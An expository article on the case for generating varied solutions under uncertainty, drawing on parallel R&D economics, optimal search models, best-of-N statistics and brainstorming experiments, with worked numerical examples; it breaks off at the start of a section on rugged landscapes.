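# Why Diversity of Solutions Matters under Uncertainty

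## What is the case for generating varied solutions?

A company that wants a new product, a laboratory that wants a vaccine and an air force that wants a better fighter plane can't tell at the outset which of several possible solutions will work. They can commit to the one that looks best, or they can start with several different ones, learn more about each, and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. Economists and creativity researchers have argued for the second approach since the 1950s, and their case has drawn new attention now that firms ask AI language models for ideas.

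A *candidate* is a proposed solution that can be tested, such as an idea, a design or a line of research. *Idea generation* produces candidates, *screening* is then judging them and choosing which to keep, and *development* turns a chosen candidate into a working product or result. Film studios go through all three steps. According to Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, a studio typically considers several hundred plot summaries for a new feature and develops a few.

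### The argument in three steps

The case for generating varied solutions starts from the fact that nobody knows beforehand which one is best. Some of the early evidence came from military aircraft. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Klein (1962), at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, followed six fighter planes from plan to finished machine. The manufacturers had designed every airframe around a particular engine. Four planes ended up with a different engine, three got different electronics, five needed extensive changes to their airframes, and three finished in roles quite unlike those planned. In a wider set of 24 weapon projects, only three kept the engine their designers had first chosen.

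Klein attributed this to the limits of prediction. The equations of aerodynamics describe a jet-engine compressor in principle, but engineers could say only very roughly which features would give a certain performance, and some designs that met the criteria for a good compressor turned out badly. Fighter designers have to find good alternatives, while bridge builders mostly know theirs and have to make the best use of them. The evidence comes from about fifty case studies, mostly of ambitious military projects, rather than a statistical sample. It supports the point for hard, unfamiliar problems and much less for routine ones, where a competent engineer may well know the answer at the start.

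Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, treat the quality of each new idea as a random draw from a range of possible values, the *quality distribution*, because nobody knows how good an idea is when it first arises. Suppose two brainstorming methods both produce ideas that average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores from the cautious method are equally likely to fall anywhere from 40 to 60, and scores from the adventurous method are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Ten ideas from the cautious method will never include one worth 90 or more, while ten independent ideas from the adventurous method will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The adventurous method also produces far more bad ideas, but Terwiesch and colleagues write that "variance is your friend" in innovation because a firm can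 discard them.

Real candidates are rarely independent. They often succeed or fail together, and *correlation* is the degree to which they do. Suppose two candidates each have a 30 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that both work or neither does, the chance stays at 30 percent and the second candidate adds nothing. For a correlation ρ between those extremes, the chance is 0.51 − 0.21ρ. Varying the candidates therefore helps here only to the extent that it makes them fail for different reasons.

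Screeners can choose only from the solutions someone has generated. Suppose they have three candidates whose true worth is 40, 55 and 62, and nobody has thought of a fourth worth 90. A flawless judge picks the 62, and better judging cannot improve on that. A judge who picks at random gets about 52 on average. If the missing solution is added to the pool, the flawless judge gets 90, and the random judge averages almost 62, about what the flawless judge got before.

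In 1979, Alexander pointed out in *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts* that even the best evaluation techniques apply only to the alternatives at hand, so good alternatives are necessary, though not sufficient, for a good decision. Research on decisions had mostly skipped the question of where alternatives come from. Decades later, Colorni and Tsoukiàs still complained in *Designing alternatives in decision problems* that textbooks take the set of alternatives as given, even though the best choice from a bad set is still bad. They also describe how a client who dislikes every option can have the analyst enlarge the set and choose again, as often as needed. The best existing option therefore limits the decision only while the set stays fixed. But someone has to notice that this option is poor, which is hard for a person who has never seen a much better one.

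People seem to overlook many of their options. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) studied personally important decisions where the full range of options was not obvious. The decision makers identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they overlooked were as good on average as the ones they listed. If the overlooked options also vary in quality about as much, the best option is more likely to be missing from the list than on it.

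### Four things called diversity

The three steps use the word "variety" in different senses, and treating these as one causes much confusion. In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in writing about diversity among scientists, where three distinct concepts share one name, and warned that it leads to problematic inferences from empirical research. The search for solutions involves four distinct senses of variety.

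*Spread in quality* is how much candidates vary in how good they are. It distinguishes the adventurous method from the cautious one, and it doesn't depend on what the candidates are. For example, a hundred designs for the same water bottle have a wide spread in quality if some are excellent and others are useless.

*Difference in concept* is how unlike the candidates are in what they propose, and it is the usual meaning of diversity. Only a set can be diverse, although a single idea can be novel, meaning that it differs from what already exists. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, notes that advocates in policy debates often speak as if one favoured option could be diverse. He breaks diversity into variety (how many types the set contains), balance (how evenly its members are spread across the types) and disparity (how different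 the types are from one another). Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but the mixed dozen is more diverse because its members differ much more from one another. Counting categories can therefore mislead, and the result depends on who drew up the categories.

*Independence of outcomes* means that candidates' successes and failures have low correlation. Investors estimate how much shares move together from past prices, and Stirling treats this as a measure special to finance. A new idea has no price history, so people who want independent candidates usually have to choose ones that look different and hope that their outcomes are independent. They may not be, since two airframes with completely different shapes can still depend on the same engine, and both will fail if it never works.

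*Variety among searchers* is variety in the people or machines that look for solutions. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, use the term *knowledge partitioning* for the division of knowledge among people, so that different people start from different places. When asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest an app that plans hikes around the migration season, while a software engineer who prefers sitting down might suggest turning workout plans into a game. Language models can be searchers too. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and usually trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. It writes one token at a time, based on the prompt and the text so far.

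Varied searchers may come up with more varied concepts, and those concepts may be more independent or differ more in quality, but neither step is certain. An experiment in which a mixed team produces dissimilar ideas does not establish that the team's best idea is any better, and a team of near-identical specialists might produce one superb idea among many failures.

### Exploration and exploitation

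Generating more candidates takes time and money that could go into improving the best one so far. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gave this trade-off its standard names. *Exploration* covers search, variation, experiment and discovery, and *exploitation* covers refinement, efficiency, selection and implementation. An organisation that only explores piles up undeveloped ideas and never becomes good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck perfecting a mediocre way of working. Generating candidates is exploration and screening them is exploitation, so the case for variety has to include both.

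March expected organisations to drift towards exploitation, because its rewards come sooner and are more certain. He also used a simulation to show how agreement can destroy useful variety. In it, fifty people hold beliefs about a reality made up of 30 either-or facts, and their organisation keeps a code of accepted beliefs. The organisation updates the code from people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, while everyone gradually adopts it. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, which are not always true. These shared beliefs were more accurate on average when people adopted the code slowly, because the code can improve only while some people still disagree with it. The simulation's parameters are invented, so it cannot show how slowly a real firm's staff should conform, but it does establish a mechanism by which early consensus reduces knowledge.

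### Two traditions and the bottleneck claim

The argument has two sources, one of which is the economics of research and development. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model around RAND's conclusion, from its work for the Air Force, that running parallel projects may be the most efficient course during the early, cheaper stages of development. *Parallel approaches* are several candidates that developers pursue at the same time, dropping the weaker ones as evidence arrives. Half a century later, Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, still described the purpose as hedging against uncertainty with a diversity of experiments or designs. Economists who study parallel R&D mostly ask how many alternatives to fund, and for how long.

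The other line of research is the study of creative problem solving. Girotra and colleagues trace much of it to *Applied Imagination*, a book in which Alex Osborn argued for brainstorming, the practice of generating ideas together in a group. His argument led to many experiments on whether groups or individuals produce more ideas. These experiments mostly counted ideas or averaged their quality, and did not examine how groups pick the promising ones.

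Deng and colleagues, marketing researchers at Columbia Business School, combine the two lines of research. They adopt the economists' view that innovation is uncertain, so consumers benefit when firms place many diverse bets. They draw on creativity research to explain why searchers converge, and add that the most novel solutions lie far apart, so a search that stays in one region misses distant ones. They then argue that idea generation is a bottleneck because it comes before screening and refinement. Later work can improve the candidates it receives, but "it cannot restore diversity that was missing from the start".

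Read narrowly, that claim repeats the logic of the missing 90 and is true of any closed pool. A more ambitious reading is that generation limits the final result more than any later stage does, but this does not follow from the order of the steps. If careless screeners keep the candidate worth 40 when one worth 62 is available, better judgement gains 22 points without any new ideas. Deng and colleagues state the bottleneck claim as a premise, and their experiments measure the range of ideas that people and models produce, not the final products. They also value variety because consumers have different tastes, which would be a reason for variety even if every firm knew exactly which product would sell best.

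### What the argument takes for granted

The case for generating varied solutions depends on being able to discard bad candidates at little cost. Terwiesch and colleagues reason that an idea can never have negative value because its owner can always drop it, though they estimate that producing one in a corporate setting costs tens to hundreds of dollars. Testing an idea can cost far more than producing it. Nelson recommended parallel projects most clearly where a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Stirling observes that deliberate diversification means giving resources to options that look worse.

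The adventurous method also needs effective screening, because it beats the cautious one only if somebody can pick out its rare successes. According to Girotra and colleagues, the quality of a group's chosen idea depends on four things: the number of ideas, their average quality, the spread in that quality, and the ability to tell good ideas from bad.

Generating varied solutions is worthwhile only if the best result matters more than the average one. Girotra and colleagues hold that most organisations facing an innovation problem would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 good ones. A factory manager would prefer 100 good units, because every unit has to work.

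## When does it pay to pursue several approaches at once?

In Nelson's model for RAND, developers build prototypes of several designs and continue with only one into the expensive work that follows. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a prototype costs, how much developers learn from it, and how much a delay costs.

### Nelson's fighter planes

Nelson published a fuller version of the model in 1961, and Scherer summarises its main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design to back. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. There is a 40 percent chance that flight tests will show the design is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of work, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Every design works in the end, so only cost and time are uncertain.

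With one prototype, the project is expected to cost $90 million and take 58 months. With two in parallel, it is expected to cost $88 million and take 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40 to 64 percent. Since a good design saves $50 million later, that increase saves an expected $12 million. A third prototype adds only 14.4 percentage points and saves an expected $7.2 million, which is less than it costs. Nelson then supposed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved, and at that price three prototypes were best.

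If prototypes had cost more than $12 million each, building even a second one would have lost money, leaving aside the value of the time saved. Nelson's case for developing several designs at once depended on cheap prototypes, a large technical advance, real doubt about which design was best, and early work that could substantially reduce that doubt.

Klein looked for evidence on that last condition. If developers learn nothing until they have spent the whole $100 million, a second approach is only insurance, and they may as well back the design with the best estimate. If spending $15 or $20 million narrows the uncertainty a good deal, they should try several designs and quickly eliminate the weaker ones. Klein's group compared 35 forecasts of completion dates, from eight missile programmes, with the actual dates. The errors shrank fairly steadily as development went on, and preliminary results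 on cost forecasts for 22 weapon systems were similar. The first half of a development period usually took much less than half of the money, so developers gained knowledge faster than they spent money.

In a comment printed with Klein's paper, Scherer replied that developers find out early whether a design is technically feasible, but often find out late whether it is reliable, cheap to run or useful in war. Klein's own radar cases support this. In ten of twelve programmes, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Testing an early prototype may therefore eliminate designs that can't work, but not those that will keep breaking down.

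Scherer also named two drawbacks of parallel efforts, apart from the price of prototypes. First-rate engineers are scarce, and spreading them over many efforts can weaken every effort. Managers can also receive alternatives faster than they can judge them, and Scherer had seen projects stall for this reason.

### How many approaches to fund

A simpler model treats each approach as a plain success or failure. Suppose there are *n* independent approaches and each succeeds with probability *p*. They all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last approach makes a difference only if all the others fail and it succeeds, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. If a success is worth *V* and each approach costs *c*, another approach is worth adding as long as

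*V* · *p* · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ *c*.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, derived this rule on the assumption that a second success is worth nothing extra.

Suppose solving a problem is worth 100, each approach costs 5, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. If each has a 20 percent chance of success, the seventh adds 5.2 to the expected value and the eighth only 4.2, so it pays to fund seven, which together have a 79 percent chance of producing a solution. If each has a 50 percent chance, it pays to fund four. If each has a 4 percent chance, even the first adds only 4, so none is worth funding.

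The best number of approaches therefore rises as the odds get worse, and then falls. It is seven when each has a 20 percent chance of success, three at 6 percent and zero below 5 percent. But if success were worth 1,000, it would pay to fund 51 approaches with a 4 percent chance each. Scherer later concluded that a lower chance of success calls for more parallel approaches, but this holds only if the prize is large enough to justify funding the first one.

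A developer can run ten approaches at once or one after another. If each has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent either way. Running them together means paying for all ten and having the answer after one period. Running them in turn and stopping at the first success means paying for about 4.5 on average, but also waiting about 4.5 periods. Scherer showed that this trade-off between time and money holds under many changes to the assumptions. The larger the yearly benefits of a solution, the more the developer loses by waiting, and the more approaches the developer should run at once.

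Nelson's fighter example left out the option of building prototypes one at a time. In Scherer's version, the Air Force builds one prototype, shelves it if it is poor and builds another, up to a limit of three. The expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any of Nelson's parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. By the same arithmetic, two parallel prototypes are better than this plan if each month of delay costs more than about half a million dollars.

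Plans that combine parallel and sequential trials can do better than either approach alone. Scherer worked out the most profitable plans for a search in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, as in the early search for drug molecules. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and the search stops after the first round that produces a success.

| Plan | Most trials it allows | Chance of success | Expected time |
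|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| Two rounds | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| Three rounds | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| Four rounds | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

The two-round plan was much more profitable than the one-round plan, but third and fourth rounds added little. Two rounds allow 66 more trials than one round, but the searcher runs only about 15 more on average because the first round often succeeds. Scherer assumed that the searcher learned nothing from failed trials, so the benefit of a second round came entirely from being able to stop after a successful first round.

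These calculations also assume that every success is worth the same. In practice, the top tenth of innovations account for between 48 and 93 percent of the profits in the samples Scherer reviewed. To see how this affects the number of trials, he simulated a firm throwing darts at a board of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. The firm kept every payoff it hit, but hitting the same one again earned nothing. At $4,000 a throw, a firm with perfect aim would throw 29 darts, one at each payoff worth more than $4,000. A firm throwing blindly did best with at least 100 throws. When throws cost so much that the firm barely broke even, the best number fell to somewhere between 15 and 40, and the results varied too much by chance for Scherer to narrow the range.

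### When the approaches share a premise

The success formula applies only to approaches that fail for separate reasons. Three independent approaches with a 30 percent chance each give a 65.7 percent chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that the three are drugs that block the same protein. There is a 50 percent chance that the protein causes the disease, and if it does, each drug has an independent 60 percent chance of working. Each drug still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 46.8 percent. Even a hundred such drugs could not raise that chance above 50 percent, because they all fail if the protein does not cause the disease.

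Fewer approaches are worth funding when they share a premise. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5 each, it pays to fund six independent approaches with a 30 percent chance of success, but only two of the drugs whose success depends on the same protein causing the disease. If a test could show whether the protein causes the disease, it would also be worth paying up to about 7 to run it first.

The premise also affects which approach to add. Suppose a company has two of the drugs and can afford one more project. A third drug of the same kind, with a 30 percent chance of success, would raise the overall chance to 46.8 percent. An unrelated treatment with only a 10 percent chance would raise it to 47.8 percent. A company that ranked projects by their individual success rates would wrongly choose the third drug, because those rates don't show that it depends on the same protein as the other two.

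Scherer observed that when a single organisation runs several approaches, they tend to keep to a fairly narrow line that its professional leaders favour. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which protect a missile's warhead by absorbing the heat of re-entry. He did not measure how common this pattern is, but it suggests asking what would make all the approaches fail together before paying for another one.

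### Trying one approach at a time

A developer who can wait for each result has to decide which approach to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher with a set of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, and the searcher pays a fee to open it. She can stop at any point and keep the best reward she has found.

Weitzman gave each box a *reservation value*. This is the sum *z* that she would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be no better than stopping. If the box costs *c* to open and holds an unknown reward *X*, and there is no delay, *z* solves

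*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box's reward would exceed *z*, counting zero when it would not. The best strategy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation value until the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each reservation value depends only on its own box, so the searcher can rank hundreds of boxes without working through every possible order.

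Suppose two boxes cost 10 each to open. The risky box has a 20 percent chance of holding 240, the safer box has a 50 percent chance of holding 100, and each is otherwise empty. The reservation value *z* of the risky box solves 0.2 × (240 − *z*) = 10, which gives 190. For the safer box, 0.5 × (100 − *z*) = 10 gives 80. The searcher should open the risky box first because its reservation value is higher, even though its average reward is lower (48 versus 50).

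If she starts with the safer box, she will open the risky one whatever she finds, because even 100 is less than 190. She therefore always pays both fees. If she starts with the risky box, a fifth of the time she finds 240 and can stop, which saves her the second fee of 10. Her expected profit is 70 if she opens the risky box first, and 68 if she opens the safer box first or both at once.

Weitzman concluded that gambles with a small chance of a high payoff should be prime candidates for early investigation. The searcher can discard a bad result, so only the upper end of a box's quality distribution affects its place in the order. The gain from trying such gambles early can be small. In Weitzman's own example, about two technologies for making the same product, the better order was worth 56.3 and the worse one 55.9. The advice also depends on being able to try something else if the gamble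 fails. A searcher who could open only one of the two boxes above should choose the safer one, for an expected profit of 40 rather than 38.

Weitzman's proof requires the rewards to be independent. If they were correlated, opening one box would reveal something about the others. Similarly, a team that can test just one of its three drugs before deciding on the others learns something about all three if their results are correlated. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should then favour a box that is highly correlated with the rest, because opening it provides more information. The opposite applies to approaches that run at the same time, because correlation only weakens the hedge.

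Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that the reservation-value rule remains optimal for many kinds of learning during the search. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let the searcher take a box without opening it, much as a firm might launch a product without a trial. This option can change both the order in which boxes should be opened and the point at which the search should stop.

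### Learning between trials

Weitzman's searcher opens one box at a time, which is a serious restriction when each result takes months. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) allows several tests in each round. In its model, an engineer has a list of designs, exactly one of which is the best, and a perfect test shows whether a design is that one. Each test costs money and each round takes time. Every failure makes the remaining designs more likely to be the best, so waiting for results lets the engineer avoid unnecessary tests.

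Suppose that exactly one of ten designs works, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that each test and each round of delay costs 1. Testing all ten at once costs 11. Testing them one at a time until one passes also costs 11 on average, for 5.5 tests and 5.5 rounds. The best plan under Loch and colleagues' rule is to test four designs, then three, then two, then one, stopping when a design passes. It costs 8.5 on average.

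The batches shrink because delay is expensive from the first round on. Scherer found that batches should grow instead when a developer has a fixed deadline and gains nothing from finishing early. To spread 60 trials over six periods at the lowest expected cost, that developer should run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17, because an early success would make the larger later batches unnecessary. This schedule saved only 3.3 percent compared with running ten trials every period, so the exact schedule matters little in this case.

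New technology can favour testing either in parallel or in sequence. Loch and colleagues describe how drug companies used to make and test perhaps five to ten compounds in each round, and moved to hundreds or thousands once automation had made each test much cheaper. Car makers gained computer simulations that give results almost immediately, which favours testing in sequence because engineers can learn from one design before choosing the next without losing much time.

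The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues argued that such tests favour parallel work, because engineers learn less from each round of testing and so need more rounds, each of which adds delay. In the published version's abstract, however, they concluded that imperfect tests make parallel strategies less attractive. Neither conclusion is safe to use as a general rule.

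All these models assume that the developer knows what to measure. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) drops that assumption. It simulates projects in which the team starts out unaware of some of the factors that determine success. Each possible design is a point on a rugged landscape whose height is the project's payoff, and the team searches by making small changes. The team can use *selectionism*, running several independent searches and keeping the best result, or *trial and error*, changing its plans and even its goals as new facts emerge.

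How trial and error compared with pursuing several approaches at once depended on whether the team could test its designs in realistic conditions. Trial and error did better when important factors were unforeseeable and tests could not show how a design would perform in the real market. Running more searches doesn't help much when the team has no reliable way to pick the best design.

When a team knows all the relevant factors, a more complex project justifies more parallel trials, because a single search is more likely to settle on a solution that beats similar ones but isn't the best available. When the team doesn't know all the factors, the best number of trials may fall as complexity grows, because the unknown factors make each trial less informative. A firm in a new market may therefore do better to show customers one rough product and revise it than to compare ten polished ones in the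 laboratory. These results come from simulated projects, without a test on real firms.

### The Manhattan Project

The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb is probably the best-known case of parallel approaches. Scherer recounts that US authorities began with five methods of producing fissionable material, and in May 1942 expected each to cost about $100 million. Their view of the best method changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites for enriching uranium were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. If they had backed it alone, they would have had to start again after nearly a year.

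The other four methods went into production. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and a different design, in which an implosion triggered the explosion.

The hedge was expensive. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the gaseous diffusion plant had cost $512 million by the end of 1945 and the electromagnetic plant $478 million, each about five times the 1942 estimate. The plutonium works at Hanford cost another $390 million. These three sites account for 73 percent of the project's spending in the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's breakdown.

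The authorities dropped only one method early and paid for several full-scale plants, which was less economical than the procedure Nelson recommended. The simple model can still justify this if success was valuable enough and every month mattered, as seemed true in wartime. But the model also treats the methods as substitutes, so that a second success is worthless, and here two uranium processes worked in combination.

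Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes management scholars who describe the project as a combination of parallel trials and trial and error, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the number of methods. All the methods also assumed that a fission bomb would explode. If that had been false, a sixth way of producing the fissile material would not have protected the project.

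## What makes a set of ideas likely to contain an excellent one?

The success formula treats every approach as either a success or a failure, but ideas for a product or a film usually differ by degree. Most would work passably, and a few would be much better than the rest. If a firm can develop only one idea out of a hundred, the other 99 matter only for what they cost. Deleting the twenty worst would raise the average quality without changing the firm's product.

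### The best of N ideas

Assume that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of ideas fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The quality of each idea is then μ + σ*Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of *N* ideas is the one with the largest *Z*, so its expected quality is

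E[best] = μ + σ · *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the average value of the largest of *N* independent draws. All *N* draws fall below a level *z* with probability Φ(*z*)ᴺ, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single draw does. Averaging over that distribution gives *m*(10) = 1.54, *m*(100) = 2.51 and *m*(1000) = 3.24. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before.

One source of ideas, A, might have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Another, B, might be worse on average, with a mean of 45, but have a standard deviation of 15.

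| Number of ideas | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 82.6 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 93.6 |

A firm that collects only one idea does better on average with source A. If it collects four or more, source B, whose ideas vary more, gives a better top idea on average, and B's lead grows with the number of ideas. Firms that develop several of their ideas also gain from this variation, but less than firms that develop only the best one. The five best of 100 ideas average about two standard deviations above the mean, which is 70 for A and 75 for B.

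The formula also lets us compare the effect of more variable ideas with that of more ideas. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 raises *m* from 2.51 to 2.75, which adds about 2.4 points to the expected quality of source A's best idea. Raising A's standard deviation from 10 to 11 would add about the same. Making ideas a tenth more variable in quality therefore helps roughly as much as doubling their number, if the mean stays the same.

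However, a wide spread helps only if it extends upwards. If nine in ten of a source's ideas are worth 60 and the tenth is worthless, its standard deviation is 18, larger than B's, but its best idea will never be worth more than 60. Evidence from patents suggests that the two ends of the distribution can move separately. Singh and Fleming, whose study Girotra and colleagues summarise, compared inventors who worked alone with inventors who collaborated, using citations to measure a patent's quality. Collaboration reduced the number of bad ideas and increased the number of very good ones, which a comparison of standard deviations alone would not show.

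### The shape of the upper tail

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, ideas far above the average are extremely rare. They are more common in distributions with a longer upper tail. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, studied this using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest value in a sample. In their model, a developer tests several designs and continues with the most profitable one.

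The theory sums up the tail in a shape parameter, ξ. When ξ is negative, quality has a ceiling. When it is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. When it is positive, the tail is heavy: at ξ = 0.25, ideas twice as good are only about sixteen times as rare, however far out one goes. A result that Girotra and colleagues prove in their appendix implies that the best of *n* ideas is expected to exceed the average idea by

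*s* · Γ(1 − ξ) · (*n*^ξ − 1)/ξ,

where *s* sets the scale of the distribution and Γ, the gamma function, gives a constant for any particular ξ. At ξ = 0 the expression becomes *s* · ln *n*. The formula needs ξ to be below 1, because the average is infinite for heavier tails.

The table below applies it to distributions that all have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with the bell curve for comparison.

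| Upper tail | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (ξ = −0.25) | 66 | 74 | 79 |
| Bell curve | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 68 | 86 | 104 |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.25) | 68 | 101 | 159 |

The shape of the tail makes almost no difference with ten ideas, but with a thousand it determines whether the search ends at 79 or 159. A firm that has seen only a handful of ideas therefore has little evidence about which kind of tail it faces.

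How a firm should respond to cheaper testing also depends on the tail. If the firm keeps adding ideas until the next one no longer repays its cost, as with parallel approaches, and the cost of a test halves, it should test twice as many ideas under an exponential tail and spend the same in total. With the heavy tail in the table, it should test about 2.5 times as many and spend 26 percent more. With the ceiling, it should test about 1.7 times as many and spend 13 percent less. Dahan and Mendelson concluded more generally that the effect of cheaper tests depends on the shape of the tail and on the scale of profits relative to the cost of a test.

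Something similar holds for online experiments that show different versions of a page to different users. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* describes earlier work, using data from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which found that the best way to experiment depends crucially on how thick the tail of the distribution of idea quality is.

Profits were concentrated in the samples that Scherer reviewed, which suggests that the earnings from innovations have a heavy tail. Most experiments on idea generation can't detect a heavy tail because judges rate the ideas from 1 to 10, so an idea that would earn a thousand times as much as another can still score at most 10. These experiments probably understate the value of a wide spread or a large number of ideas.

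### Working alone before working together

Girotra and colleagues tested how a group's way of working affects its best ideas. They put 44 students from a product design course, all trained in generating ideas, into groups of four. In the team arrangement, the four worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid arrangement, they worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20, for the same total time. Every student did both, some starting with the team arrangement and others with the hybrid one. The tasks were to think of sports and fitness products that students might buy, and products for their rooms.

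The students produced 443 ideas. A separate panel of 41 MBA students rated the business value of the ideas, with at least 20 ratings per idea. Another 88 college students, the target market, rated how likely they were to buy each product, with at least 44 ratings per idea. Both scales ran from 1 to 10.

| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average business value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
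| Average purchase intent | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Business value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Purchase intent for the five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |

The gap between the best ideas was much wider than the gap between the averages, as the best-of-*N* formula predicts when one method yields 2.4 times as many ideas. The size of the gap also roughly fits. The hybrid groups' five best ideas were ahead by 0.85 points in business value, and the difference in averages accounts for 0.27 of that. If quality follows a bell curve, the five best of 28 ideas should average about half a standard deviation higher than the five best of 12. The 13 sample ideas that Girotra and colleagues print have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the larger number of ideas should add a little under 0.6 points, which is nearly all of the remaining gap.

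Variety explains little of the advantage of letting people work alone first. Girotra and colleagues had expected people who start alone to explore more broadly and produce a wider spread in quality, but they found no clear difference. Teams' ideas varied somewhat less in purchase intent, because they built on one another, and if anything slightly more in business value. The experiment is good evidence for letting people work alone first, since they produce more ideas and slightly better ones, but it isn't evidence that greater variety is the reason.

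The experiment also tested a common argument for brainstorming, that people improve on each other's suggestions. Three judges sorted every idea by type of product, by activity or room, and by main benefit, and an idea counted as building on the previous one if the two shared these features. Teams built on previous ideas more often, but the resulting ideas were no better, and by one measure they were worse. Most of the hybrid groups' advantage disappeared when the groups picked their own five favourites, because they judged their own ideas poorly.

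### When ideas resemble one another

The formula for the best idea assumes that each idea's quality is independent of the others'. In practice, ideas that meet the same need or use the same solution tend to be good or bad together, as with the three drugs that blocked the same protein.

To add resemblance to the formula, split each idea's quality into a part that it shares with all the others and a part of its own:

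quality of idea *i* = μ + σ(√ρ · *C* + √(1 − ρ) · *Zᵢ*),

where *C* and each *Zᵢ* are independent standard normal draws. Any two ideas then have correlation ρ. The shared part *C* moves the whole set up or down, and it averages zero. Picking the best idea can't improve it, since every idea in the set has the same *C*. Choice works only on the individual parts, so

E[best] = μ + σ · √(1 − ρ) · *m*(*N*).

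The best of 1,000 ideas with a correlation of 0.5 is expected to lie √0.5 × 3.24, or 2.29, standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 55 independent ideas. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of 1,000 is expected to lie 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, which is lower than the 1.54 expected for the best of ten independent ideas.

The shared part also makes the result less certain. If σ is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the shared part has a standard deviation of 7.1, so about one time in six it lowers every idea in the set, including the best one, by more than 7 points.

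Real ideas usually come in families, with strong resemblance within each family and little between families. If 100 ideas from source A all belong to one family, with a correlation of 0.5 between members, the best is expected to be worth about 68. If they form ten unrelated families of ten, with the same correlation within each family, the best is expected to be worth about 74, close to the 75 expected from 100 fully independent ideas. A searcher can therefore get most of the benefit of diversity by covering ten families, without making every idea independent.

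Conceptual differences between ideas reduce the correlation between their outcomes only when the ideas differ in something that affects their success. Two different airframes may still fail together if they depend on the same engine. Nearly identical ideas can also have very different outcomes, as when two water bottles differ only in the cap and one of them leaks.

### Rugged landscapes

As with the leaking cap, the value of one choice often depends on others. The standard model of this, from evolutionary biology, is a rugged landscape like the one in Sommer and Loch's simulations, where height represents a design's value. In Kauffman's NK model, a design is a set of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each depends on *K* of the others. Levinthal applied the model to firms in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997).

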